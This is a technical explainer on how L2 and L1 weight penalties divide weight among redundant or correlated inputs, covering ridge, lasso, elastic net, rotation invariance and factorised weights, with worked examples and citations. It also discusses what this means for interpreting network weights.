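# Why an L2 penalty spreads weight across redundant features, and when depth or factorisation reverses it

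## Two identical inputs: how each penalty divides the weight

An L2 penalty is a term added to the training loss of a statistical model or neural network to discourage large weights. It is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, while the main alternative, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Both keep weights small, and on many problems they give similar predictions. They differ most when several inputs carry the same information, because many combinations of weights then give the same prediction and only the penalty distinguishes them. The L2 penalty is smallest when the inputs share the weight, whereas sharing doesn't reduce the L1 penalty. This difference matters to anyone who tries to understand a network by looking at its weights, because a function spread across many weights is harder to find than one held in a single weight.

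### What a penalty adds to training

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k. Training means choosing weights that make a loss small, here half the average squared difference between prediction and target. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_k²) to that loss, and an L1 penalty adds λ(|w₁| + … + |w_k|). Whoever trains the model chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Statisticians call linear regression with the L2 penalty ridge regression, and with the L1 penalty the lasso.

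In neural network training, the L2 penalty is usually called weight decay. *Weight Decay*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains the name using the training step. The slope of (λ/2)w² is λw, so a gradient step of size η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and then subtracts η times the gradient of the data loss. The penalty and the decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but not under adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

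The chapter also shows why a penalty is needed, using the example of two thermometers hanging side by side. Each reads the room temperature plus a little noise of its own. Weights of (1, 1) and (501, −499) both add up to 2, so they give nearly the same prediction whenever the two readings agree. On a small sample, ordinary least squares may produce the second pair because the tiny difference between the readings happened to line up with noise in the target. The squared weights sum to 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so even a very small λ rules out the second pair.

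### Why people who read networks hope for few nonzero weights

Mechanistic interpretability means trying to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Much of the work is tracing circuits, the parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Every nonzero weight is a connection that a researcher has to follow or find a reason to ignore, and nearly all the weights in an ordinary network are nonzero.

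Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero. They reason that a neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few of the network's internal channels, which discourages training from spreading one concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than it needs. For a set of simple tasks on Python code, the smallest circuits that could do them were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. However, these sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the best dense ones.

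Finding a small circuit does not show that each weight in it has a single describable job. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether individual weights have such jobs. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule describing those places, and checked the rule on fresh text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The fairest comparison is between the 10% and the 1.5%, because those two models share an architecture and a training corpus. Sparsity therefore helps a good deal, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail the test.

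The hope that a weight penalty will make a network easier to interpret predates transformers. In *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2010) gave four reasons to use L2 weight decay in these machines, which are two-layer networks that learn the probability distribution of their data. According to Hinton, decay reduces overfitting, frees hidden units that have become stuck always on or always off, and speeds up the random sampling that training relies on. It also makes the pattern of inputs that each hidden unit responds to "smoother and more interpretable by shrinking useless weights". Hinton wrote that L1 often drives many weights to exactly zero while a few grow quite large, which can make the weights easier to interpret, and that on images it often produces features confined to a small patch.

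Hinton thus credited both penalties with making weights more readable, based on laboratory experience and without measuring the effect. But his remark about L2 concerns useless weights, whereas a redundant weight carries real information that another weight also carries. A small calculation shows what L2 does with redundant weights.

### The L2 penalty shares the weight equally

Suppose the target is y = x, where x has mean zero and variance one, and the model receives k copies of x as inputs. Its prediction is s·x, where s is the sum of the k weights. The data determine only s, so without a penalty, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, such as 501 and −500 when k = 2.

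With the L2 penalty, training minimises

½(1 − s)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_k²).

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight wᵢ to zero gives λwᵢ = 1 − s. The right-hand side is the same for every copy, so the weights are all equal. Substituting s = k·w gives w = 1/(k + λ) for each copy and k/(k + λ) for the total. The table shows the result at λ = 0.5, along with the L1 total.

| Copies of x | L2: weight on each copy | L2: total | L1: total |
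|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.952 | 0.5 |

The total weight under L2 approaches 1 as the number of copies, k, grows. It equals 1/(1 + λ/k), which is what a single copy would get under a penalty of λ/k, so redundancy weakens the shrinkage. Ten copies at λ = 0.5 get the same total weight as one copy at λ = 0.05. If a dataset records one signal ten times and an unrelated signal once, L2 with λ = 0.5 shrinks the first signal's total weight by about 5% and the second's by a third.

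Ridge regression gives k identical predictors equal coefficients. A common rule of thumb, stated by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, is that each gets 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone, but this is exact only as λ goes to zero. At λ = 0.5, a single copy gets 0.667, and each of two copies gets 0.4 rather than half of that, 0.333.

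Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that any strictly convex penalty, not only the squared one, gives identical inputs identical weights for every λ above zero. A strictly convex penalty is one whose graph curves upward everywhere, with no straight stretches. If the penalty also treats the inputs alike, the proof is short. Suppose the best solution gave two copies different weights. Swapping those weights would leave both the predictions and the penalty unchanged. Averaging the original and swapped solutions would also leave the predictions unchanged, but strict convexity gives the average a smaller penalty, so the original could not have been the best.

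Gradient descent reaches the equal split because the data give the weights on identical inputs identical updates, which leave the gap between them unchanged, while decay multiplies that gap by 1 − ηλ at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the factor is 0.95, and less than 1% of the starting gap remains after a hundred steps. The general formula for ridge regression in Dive into Deep Learning gives the same answer. It multiplies the least-squares solution by μ/(μ + λ) along each direction in weight space, where μ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. For k copies, μ equals k along the direction in which all the weights move together, which recovers k/(k + λ). Along any direction that only moves weight from one copy to another, μ is zero, so the penalty removes any difference between the weights.

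An earlier edition of Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* said that a model that spreads its weight over many features may be more robust to a measurement error in one of them. But spreading also makes the weights harder to interpret. Deleting one of the ten copies lowers the prediction by only a tenth, so someone who tests the weights one at a time would class each as minor, even though together they make up the whole model.

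### The L1 penalty leaves the split open

With the L1 penalty, if all weights are zero or positive, their absolute values add up to s. Training then minimises ½(1 − s)² + λs, which gives s = 1 − λ, or 0.5 when λ = 0.5. This objective depends only on s, not on the number of copies or how the weight is divided among them. With two copies, (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.4) are therefore equally good solutions. The penalty excludes only splits with opposite signs, because their absolute values add up to more than s.

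*Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, a set of New York University lecture slides (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019), compares pairs of weights that sum to 4. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all have a sum of absolute values of 4, but their sums of squares are 16, 8 and 10. For the pair (−1, 5), both sums are larger, at 6 and 26.

When two inputs are identical, the lasso does not determine how to divide the weight between them. Zou and Hastie proved that you can move weight freely between the two copies in any lasso solution and still have a solution. Friedman and colleagues, who wrote glmnet, the most widely used software for these models, say that the lasso problem "breaks down" in this extreme case. R-universe's *An Introduction to glmnet* says that, among correlated predictors, the lasso "tends to pick one of them and discard the others". People often say the same of redundant inputs in general,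 but it is a fair description of what usually happens only when the inputs are similar and not identical.

The software still returns an answer, which often looks like a choice of one copy over the other. It adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. If both weights start at zero and λ = 0.5, the first update takes the first copy's correlation with the target, which is 1, and subtracts 0.5, giving a weight of 0.5. This leaves 0.5x of the target. The second copy has a correlation of 0.5 with that remainder, so subtracting 0.5 leaves its weight at zero. The result is (0.5, 0), and putting the columns in the other order would give (0, 0.5).

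Plain gradient descent on the same objective preserves the initial gap between the two weights, because both receive the same gradient from the data and the same constant pull from the penalty. Weights that start at 0.01 and 0.03 finish at 0.24 and 0.26. A zero in the first solution is therefore a result of the algorithm and the order of the columns, not of any difference between the two inputs.

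Exact ties are rare in ordinary regression data. *The lasso problem and uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2013) shows that when the inputs come from a continuous probability distribution, the lasso has a single solution with probability one, however many inputs there are. Exact ties need something that produces exact duplicates, such as a column entered twice. Adding any L2 penalty to the L1 penalty, however small, as Zou and Hastie's elastic net does, makes the objective strictly convex and restores the equal split.

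### The splitting cost

Both penalties belong to one family, in which a weight w costs |w|^p. Zou and Hastie discuss the family under its statistical name, bridge regression. The L2 penalty has p = 2 and the L1 penalty has p = 1. Now take a single weight w and divide it equally among k copies. Each share costs |w/k|^p and there are k of them, so the total is

k · |w/k|^p = k^(1−p) · |w|^p.

The factor k^(1−p) is the splitting cost. When it is below 1, dividing the weight is cheaper than leaving it whole.

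| Exponent p | Splitting cost | Two copies | Ten copies | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (L2) | 1/k | 0.50 | 0.10 | equal shares |
| 1 (L1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | any split with matching signs |
| 2/3 | k^(1/3) | 1.26 | 2.15 | all on one copy |
| near 0 | almost k | almost 2 | almost 10 | all on one copy |

When the exponent p is above 1, splitting the weight equally gives the smallest penalty for a given total. When p is below 1, the equal split gives the largest penalty of all the splits with matching signs, and putting all the weight on one copy gives the smallest. Penalties with p below 1 therefore select one copy even when the copies are identical, which is what people say the lasso does. The penalty is the same whichever copy is selected, so the starting point or the algorithm determines which of the k solutions training reaches.

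As p approaches 0, |w|^p approaches 1 for every nonzero weight, so the penalty becomes a count of the nonzero weights. A limit on that count is an L0 constraint, which Gao and colleagues imposed on their transformers. The exponent 2/3 arises when three trained weights multiply together to make one, because an ordinary L2 penalty on the three amounts to a penalty with exponent 2/3 on their product.

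### The circle and the diamond

Textbooks usually explain the difference between the two penalties with a picture in which the weights are limited in size, instead of a penalty being added to the loss. With two weights, the L2 limit is a disk around the origin and the L1 limit is a diamond with its corners on the axes. Curves of equal loss form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the best weights within the limit lie where the smallest ellipse touches the disk or diamond. An ellipse nearly always touches the disk at a point where both weights are nonzero, but it often touches the diamond at a corner, where one weight is exactly zero. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, uses this comparison to explain why the lasso can set coefficients to zero.

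When the two inputs are identical, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so its contours are parallel straight lines at 45 degrees instead of ellipses. Kempe and Rosenberg draw the case for a budget of 2. The line touches the L2 disk at one point, where both weights equal √2, or about 1.41. The upper right edge of the L1 diamond also runs at 45 degrees, so the line lies along the whole edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and every point on that edge is a solution, including the corners. The usual argument that L1 picks a corner applies only when the lines are tilted relative to the edge, and even a slight difference in scale between the inputs tilts them.

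For exponents below 1, the sides of the region bow inward and the diamond becomes a four-pointed star. The same 45-degree line, moving in from outside, first touches the star only at the two tips where one weight is zero.

### What the next small amount of weight costs

The picture is hard to extend beyond two or three weights. An explanation that generalises more easily looks at how fast the penalty grows as a weight gets larger. Under L2 this rate is λw, which approaches zero as the weight does, while under L1 it is λ for a weight of any size.

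Suppose one copy of x has a weight of 0.8 and the other has a weight of zero. Moving a small amount of weight from the first to the second doesn't change the prediction. Under L2, the move lowers the penalty on the first copy by 0.8λ per unit and barely raises the penalty on the second. The total penalty keeps falling as more weight moves, until the two weights are equal. Under L1, the penalty falls by λ per unit on the first copy and rises by λ per unit on the second, so the move doesn't change the total.

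The penalty's slope also explains why L2 sets so few weights exactly to zero. Fleuret's *L2 and L1 penalties*, part of a deep learning course, works through a loss with a single weight whose slope at zero is −3/2. Adding an L2 penalty of 4w² reduces the best weight from 1 to about 0.17. A larger penalty coefficient would reduce it further, but never to zero, because the penalty's slope is zero there and cannot offset the slope of the loss. An L1 penalty of 2|w| has a slope of 2 right up to zero, which exceeds 3/2, so the best weight is exactly zero. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms for Penalized Regression* attributes the lasso's greater success at deleting irrelevant predictors to the fact that |b| is much larger than b² when b is small. At b = 0.01, for example, it is a hundred times larger.

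Fleuret also trained a small image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits with each penalty. Stronger L2 penalties pulled the weights closer to zero. The L1 update stopped a weight at zero when it would otherwise have overshot. A mild L1 penalty set about 11% of the weights to exactly zero, and the test error rose only slightly, from 6.4% to 6.8%. An L1 penalty four times stronger set 62% of them to zero, and the error rose to about 10%.

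With an exponent below 1, the penalty instead rises more slowly as the weight grows. At p = 2/3, with the penalty's coefficient set to 1, it rises by about 1.44 per unit of weight at a weight of 0.1 and about 0.90 at a weight of 0.4. Shifting weight from the smaller copy to the larger one therefore lowers the total penalty, and each shift makes the next one lower it more, until the smaller copy's weight reaches zero.

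## Linear regression with correlated and useless inputs

Redundant inputs usually overlap without matching exactly, as people's height and arm span do. The L2 penalty still spreads weight across them, even onto an input that plays no part in producing the target. The L1 penalty tends to set some of their weights to zero, but chance variation in the sample can determine which ones. Many datasets also contain inputs that have nothing to do with the target. When there are many of these, the penalties differ even more, because a model with an L2 penalty can need far more training examples to learn to ignore them than one with an L1 penalty.

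### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean zero and variance one, with correlation 0.9. The target is y = x₁, so x₂ adds no information once x₁ is known, and regression without a penalty finds the weights (1, 0).

Ridge regression shrinks this solution along the principal directions of the inputs. For two inputs on the same scale, one principal direction is (1, 1), where both weights move together, and the other is (1, −1), where one weight rises as the other falls. The shrinkage factor for each direction is again μ/(μ + λ), and the variance μ is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the first direction and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

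1. Split the unpenalised solution into its two components: (1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5).
2. Multiply the first component by 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 and the second by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which gives (0.475, 0.475) and (0.25, −0.25).
3. Add the results to get the ridge weights, (0.725, 0.225).

The inputs x₁ and x₂ vary a lot along the direction they share, so the penalty hardly changes the component of the weights in that direction. They vary little along the direction that distinguishes them, so the penalty halves the difference between their weights. As a result, x₂ gets some weight, though it had none without the penalty.

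Zou and Hastie describe the same effect by rewriting ridge regression as ordinary least squares with every correlation between inputs divided by 1 + λ, after which all the weights are divided by 1 + λ. In the example, ridge treats the correlation between x₁ and x₂ as 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Least squares gives x₂ no weight because x₁ fully accounts for x₂'s correlation with the target. With the smaller correlation that ridge uses, x₁ accounts for only part of it, and x₂ gets weight for the rest.

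The lasso with λ = 0.1 gives weights (0.9, 0), which leaves an error of y − 0.9x₁ = 0.1x₁. At a lasso solution, an input with a positive weight must have a covariance of exactly λ with the remaining error, and an input with zero weight must have a covariance no larger than λ in size. Both conditions hold here, since the covariance is 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for x₂. The same check works for any λ below 1, where the weights are (1 − λ, 0) and the covariances are λ and 0.9λ.

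| λ | Ridge weights | Lasso weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.952, 0.043) | (0.99, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.725, 0.225) | (0.9, 0) |
| 1 | (0.373, 0.282) | (0, 0) |
| 10 | (0.085, 0.075) | (0, 0) |

As λ grows, the ratio of the ridge weights approaches 1 to 0.9, the ratio of the inputs' correlations with the target. The weights of a heavily penalised ridge model therefore reflect how strongly each input is associated with the target, but give little indication of which input produces the target. Prediction error would not reveal this problem, because at λ = 0.1 the mean squared error is only about 0.015 for ridge and 0.010 for the lasso, compared with a target variance of 1.

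### The effect of scale

The effects of both penalties depend on the units of the inputs. Kempe and Rosenberg consider x₂ = 2x₁. A given contribution to the prediction needs half as much weight on x₂ as on x₁. The L1 penalty for that contribution is therefore half as large on x₂, so the lasso puts all the weight there. For a given prediction, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weights on x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 1 to 2. If the target is x₁ and λ = 0.1, the lasso gives (0, 0.475) and ridge gives (0.196, 0.392). Because the values of x₂ are also twice as large, x₂ supplies four-fifths of the ridge prediction.

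The lecture slides *Lasso vs. Ridge*, from Introduction to Machine Learning, give an example with five inputs, the last of which has a true coefficient of 5. Changing that input's unit from metres to centimetres divides its least-squares coefficient by 100, from 5.205 to 0.052, and does not change the other four. In ridge regression with λ = 10, the same change takes the fifth coefficient from 4.636 per metre to 0.051 per centimetre, or 5.1 per metre, because the penalty on such a small number is negligible. The other coefficients also grow, the first from 0.709 to 0.802. According to the slides, a change of unit can also force an input out of a lasso model, especially when inputs are highly correlated.

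The lasso selected x₂ only because of the choice of units, so the usual remedy is to standardise the inputs to equal variance. This turns x₂ = 2x₁ back into an exact copy of x₁, and the lasso penalty is then the same whichever input carries the weight.

### Near-copies and the accidents of a sample

In the correlation-0.9 example the lasso identified the right input, but the calculation used exact correlations. A real sample gives only estimates. Let c₁ and c₂ be the sample correlations of two standardised inputs with a standardised target, and let ρ be the inputs' correlation with each other. If both lasso weights are positive, the optimality condition requires

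c₁ − w₁ − ρw₂ = λ and c₂ − ρw₁ − w₂ = λ.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ − w₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ). The same steps for ridge give (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ + λ). When the inputs are near-copies, 1 − ρ is tiny, so the lasso greatly magnifies a small difference between the correlations. The λ in the denominator prevents this in ridge.

Suppose ρ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, and one sample gives correlations of 0.905 and 0.895. By the lasso formula, the gap between the weights would be 1, but their total is only about 0.8, so the second weight is zero and the solution is (0.805, 0). If another sample gives 0.895 and 0.905, the solution is (0, 0.805). Ridge gives (0.476, 0.385) in the first sample and (0.385, 0.476) in the second. With 40 observations of normally distributed data and true correlations of 0.9 for both inputs, chance produces a difference of about 0.01 between the sample correlations.

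A zero in a lasso model therefore doesn't show that an input is irrelevant. Introduction to Machine Learning demonstrates this with a simulated target that depends on five inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.2. The last two inputs are strongly correlated. As the penalty increases, the lasso soon removes the fifth input, although it matters as much as the others, while ridge gives the correlated pair similar weights. The slides call the lasso's selection "somewhat arbitrary", but it isn't random, because the data, the optimisation method and its settings determine it.

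Dropping near-copies can also waste information. Kempe and Rosenberg ask whether you should estimate an unknown quantity from one noisy measurement or from the average of three. If each measurement has an error variance of 1, the average has a variance of 1/3, because the independent errors partly cancel. Their regression example has two hidden quantities, z₁ and z₂, and three slightly noisy measurements of each. The target is 3z₁ − 1.5z₂ plus noise with a variance of 4. As they varied the penalty, the lasso's division of weight within each group of three looked almost arbitrary. Using only one measurement from each group loses little accuracy here, because most of the error comes from noise in the target. The lowest possible expected squared error is about 4.43 with one measurement from each group and about 4.15 with all six.

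Ridge weights are more stable but harder to interpret. In the first example, the weight of 0.225 on x₂ would lead a reader to think that x₂ contributes to the target, when it only resembles x₁. Ridge is less likely to hide an input that carries information about the target, but when inputs are near-copies, neither set of weights is enough to show which one produces the target.

### The elastic net

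Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to set useless weights to zero while keeping groups of correlated inputs together. It minimises the squared error plus λ₁ times the sum of the absolute weights plus λ₂ times the sum of the squared weights. The two penalties shrink the weights twice, so Zou and Hastie multiply the fitted weights by 1 + λ₂.

They also proved a limit on how far apart the weights of two correlated inputs can be before that final multiplication. Centre the target and each input, and scale each input so that its squared values add up to 1 over the sample. If two inputs with correlation ρ receive weights of the same sign, then

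|wᵢ − wⱼ| / ‖y‖ ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared target values. With λ₂ = 1, the weights can differ by at most 0.45‖y‖ when the correlation is 0.9 and by at most 0.14‖y‖ when it is 0.99.

The proof again subtracts one optimality condition from the other. The L1 terms cancel because the weights have the same sign, which leaves λ₂(wᵢ − wⱼ) equal to the dot product of the remaining error and the difference between the two inputs. That difference has length √(2(1 − ρ)), and the remaining error has length at most ‖y‖, since otherwise setting every weight to zero would be better. The subtraction also limits the size of one weight when the other is zero, so with a large enough λ₂ the elastic net can't put a big weight on one input and none on its near-copy.

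This stability is a drawback when the extra input is useless. In the correlation-0.9 example, adding an L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 to the L1 penalty changes the solution from (0.9, 0) to (0.675, 0.175), before any rescaling, so x₂ gets a nonzero weight again.

Zou and Hastie compared the methods on four kinds of simulated data. The table gives the median mean squared error over 50 datasets of each kind.

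| Inputs that affect the target | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8, with unequal weights | 3.06 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| All 8, with equal weights | 3.87 | 2.84 | 3.16 |
| 20 of 40, every pair correlated at 0.5 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 56.6 |
| 15 of 40, in three groups of five near-copies | 46.6 | 64.5 | 34.5 |

The elastic net had a lower error than the lasso every time, but ridge beat both when at least half of the inputs mattered equally. The last row has both redundant and useless inputs, with 25 of the 40 being pure noise. The true number of useful inputs was 15, and the lasso kept a median of 11 inputs while the elastic net kept 16.

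Their example from medicine uses the activity of 7,129 genes to distinguish two types of leukaemia. Genes in the same biological pathway often rise and fall together, and a researcher would want to see the whole group. The lasso can never select more inputs than there are observations, so with 38 training patients it could have selected at most 38 genes. The elastic net selected 45 and classified all 34 test patients correctly, while four other methods made between one and four errors. A difference of one patient from the best of these is weak evidence of better prediction, and the longer gene list is the clearer benefit. However, the grouping bound guarantees little here, because cross-validation led to λ₂ = 0.01, at which the bound for two genes with a correlation of 0.99 is 14‖y‖.

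### Why an L2 penalty ignores the coordinate axes

The elastic net simulations included at most 25 useless inputs. The difference between L1 and L2 becomes much larger when there are hundreds, because of a symmetry of the L2 penalty.

Rotating the inputs replaces each one with a weighted sum of the originals while preserving all distances and angles. With two inputs, a 45-degree rotation produces (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A learning algorithm is rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when you apply the same rotation to the training and test inputs.

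Linear models with an L2 penalty have this property. If the inputs are rotated, rotating the weights in the same way leaves both the predictions and the sum of squared weights unchanged. Every candidate solution therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same loss and the same penalty, so the best solution rotates with the data. The L1 penalty breaks this symmetry. A 45-degree rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), whose squares still add up to 1 but whose absolute values add up to 1.41. Among solutions of equal length, those along one of the original axes have the smallest L1 penalty.

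Suppose only one of d inputs affects the target, and the inputs are distributed in the same way in every direction. A rotation-invariant algorithm cannot take advantage of the target depending on a single input. It does exactly as well as it would if the target were an equal mixture of all d inputs, because each problem is a rotation of the other. It has to find an arbitrary direction in d-dimensional space, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d. An algorithm that favours single inputs mainly has to distinguish between d candidates, so it needs only about log d examples if each example rules out a fixed fraction of those remaining.

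### Ng's comparison of L1 and L2

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, made this precise for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. Suppose every input is between −1 and 1, and some set of weights, none larger than a fixed limit, predicts well using only r of the d inputs. Ng proved that with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to predict nearly as well grows only as log d, and at most polynomially in r, the weight limit and the desired accuracy. The proof assumes that the trainer chooses the penalty's strength using held-out data.

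Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant algorithm, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first input exceeds a threshold, yet the algorithm needs at least on the order of d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. The proof starts from an older theorem that for any algorithm, some problem with a linear boundary between the two labels needs that many examples. Ng rotates that problem until the boundary depends on the first input alone. A rotation-invariant algorithm performs the same before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many examples for the rotated problem.

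This is a worst-case result, because the proof uses an unfavourable distribution of inputs. Ng therefore also ran experiments with normally distributed inputs, 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, of which one was relevant. The error stayed low with L1 even at 1,000 inputs, but with L2 it quickly approached 50%, the rate for random guessing. L1 also did better with many inputs when three were relevant, and when every input was relevant but each mattered half as much as the one before.

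Ng's list of rotation-invariant algorithms includes logistic regression with no penalty, the perceptron, most support vector machines, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from random weights that favour no direction. Removing the L2 penalty from such a model doesn't make it favour single inputs. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, explain why rotation invariance extends to deep networks. If the first layer is fully connected, the network uses the inputs only through weighted sums. The gradient for each neuron's incoming weights is a multiple of the input vector, so rotating the inputs rotates every update and leaves the weighted sums, and everything computed from them, unchanged. Weight decay under plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry because it only multiplies the weights by a constant.

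### More examples than inputs

Earlier lower bounds on error in linear regression are above zero only when there are fewer examples than inputs. If the target equals one of d inputs and a rotation-invariant algorithm has seen k of d mutually perpendicular examples, its error is at least 1 − k/d. This bound falls to zero at k = d, where least squares recovers a noise-free target exactly.

Warmuth and colleagues showed that a disadvantage remains when the labels are noisy. In their setting the target is the first input plus normally distributed noise of variance σ². The training set consists of d perpendicular examples in a randomly rotated arrangement, repeated m times with fresh noise, for a total of n = md. They measure error as the squared distance between the learned and true weights, which here equals the expected squared prediction error beyond the unavoidable noise. Every rotation-invariant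 algorithm has an expected error of at least

((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

Algorithms that treat the coordinates separately can reach an error of about σ² log d/(md), which is lower by a factor of roughly d/log d when m is large compared with σ². Warmuth and colleagues proved this rate for multiplicative updates, which change each weight roughly in proportion to its current size, and for gradient descent with each weight written as a product of two trained numbers. Both converge to the ordinary least-squares solution, so training has to stop early, when the weights pass close to the true ones.

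The lower bound also applies to ridge regression with the best possible λ, and ridge almost attains it. In this setting all the principal directions have the same variance, so ridge multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor. It can reduce the noise in the useless weights only by shrinking the useful one by that same factor.

With d = 1,024, m = 100 and σ² = 1, there are 102,400 examples. Each least-squares weight has a random error of about 0.003, and the squared errors of all the weights add up to 0.0100. The best ridge penalty multiplies the weights by 100/101 and lowers this total only to 0.0099. With perpendicular examples, the lasso instead subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each least-squares weight and sets to zero any that would change sign. Subtracting 0.0116 removes nearly all the useless weights and reduces the useful one from 1 to about 0.988. The expected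 total squared error is then about 0.000145, almost 70 times smaller than ridge's.

The repeated examples make the mathematics easier, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Warmuth and colleagues also proved a bound of about the same size for examples drawn independently from a rotationally symmetric distribution with at least 12 inputs.

### Labels that are noisy by nature

In classification, sampling the labels can add noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to logistic regression. In its model, a weighted sum of s useful inputs out of d determines the probability that an example's label is positive. If these probabilities are the training targets and the inputs are linearly independent, more than d examples are enough to recover the weights exactly. Usually, though, the training data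 contain only hard labels, each a yes or no drawn with that probability.

With hard labels, every rotation-invariant algorithm has an excess loss (the expected loss on new data minus the lowest achievable) of at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. This holds whether or not training stops early. If each weight is written as a product of two factors, gradient descent that stops at the right time has an excess loss that scales as (s log d)/n, where s is the number of useful inputs. With 1,000 inputs, five of them useful, d − 1 is 999 and s log d is about 35, although the unknown constants also affect the comparison.

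Both results assume independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variances, and at least on the order of d examples. The upper bound also requires the smallest useful weight to stay above a fixed size as the problem grows. Since the squared weights add up to 1, this limits the number of useful inputs. The theorem's bound on the squared distance from the true weights contains a term that doesn't shrink as n increases, and is about 0.03 under the paper's assumptions. The theorem therefore establishes the s log d/n rate only while the other terms are larger than this constant. In simulations averaged over ten datasets, the excess loss of both methods changed with d as expected from the two rates.

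### Inputs that are not symmetric

The lower bounds can fail when inputs are not distributed the same way in every direction, and real inputs rarely are. Warmuth and colleagues give a counterexample in which the useful input has twice the scale of the others. A rotation-invariant algorithm that uses the direction of greatest variance as its weight vector then finds the target immediately. Ridge regression would also benefit, because it shrinks high-variance directions least. But the useful input could just as easily have low variance, and ridge would then shrink it most.

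Ghosh and colleagues repeated their simulations with inputs whose variance decreased steadily from one direction to the next. The gap between the two kinds of algorithm persisted, but they have no proof for this case. Warmuth and colleagues tested networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A network with two hidden layers and a fully connected input layer classified 85% of the test images correctly. When they doubled the number of inputs by adding random-noise pixels, its accuracy fell to 71%, while a version with two-factor input weights stayed at 85%. The fully connected network's weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the image pixels, so the size of a weight was a poor guide to whether its input was useful.

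## Weights built as products of several factors

Without any penalty, Warmuth and colleagues got gradient descent to ignore useless inputs by writing each weight as a product of two trained numbers. An L2 penalty on these two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. With three or more factors, the L2 penalty is lowest when one of several identical inputs has all the weight. Whether weight decay spreads weight across redundant features therefore depends on how many factors make up each weight.

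### Two factors

Suppose a model replaces a weight w with the product u·v and trains u and v with the L2 penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²). The predictions depend only on the effective weight w, which multiplies the input, and many pairs of factors give the same w. For w = 0.25, the factors could be 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, or 1 and 0.25, whose squares add up to about 1.06. Pairs with the same product fit the data equally well, so the total loss is lowest for the pair with the smallest penalty.

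A square is never negative, so (|u| − |v|)² ≥ 0. Multiplying this out gives

u² + v² ≥ 2|u·v| = 2|w|,

with equality when both factors have size √|w|. The smallest possible penalty for an effective weight of w is therefore λ|w|, which is an L1 penalty.

For a single input x with target y = x and λ = 0.5, an L2 penalty on the weight w gives w = 0.667. If w = uv and the same penalty applies to u and v instead, then u = v = 0.707 and w = 0.5, which is also the lasso solution.

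The slope of the L2 penalty on u is λu, which vanishes as u approaches zero, but when the factors are small, each one also has less effect on the product w = uv. To raise w by a small amount, u must rise by that amount divided by v. The penalty therefore rises by λu/v per unit of w, which equals λ when the factors are equal, however small they are.

Factoring every weight of a linear model in this way gives a diagonal linear network, which Warmuth and colleagues call a spindly network. Each input has its own hidden unit, and each hidden unit has one connection to the output. The network can compute the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but its L2 penalty depends on the choice of axes because each product belongs to a single input.

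*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the equivalence with the lasso to calculate how well diagonal networks predict when the true weights fall off gradually in size. When the penalty λ is too small and the labels are noisy, the error peaks when there are about as many examples as inputs. Near that peak, reducing a small λ tenfold multiplies the excess error by about 4.6. With the best λ, the error falls as fast as any method could achieve. Parts of the derivation use equations outside the conditions under which they have been proved, but simulations closely matched the predictions.

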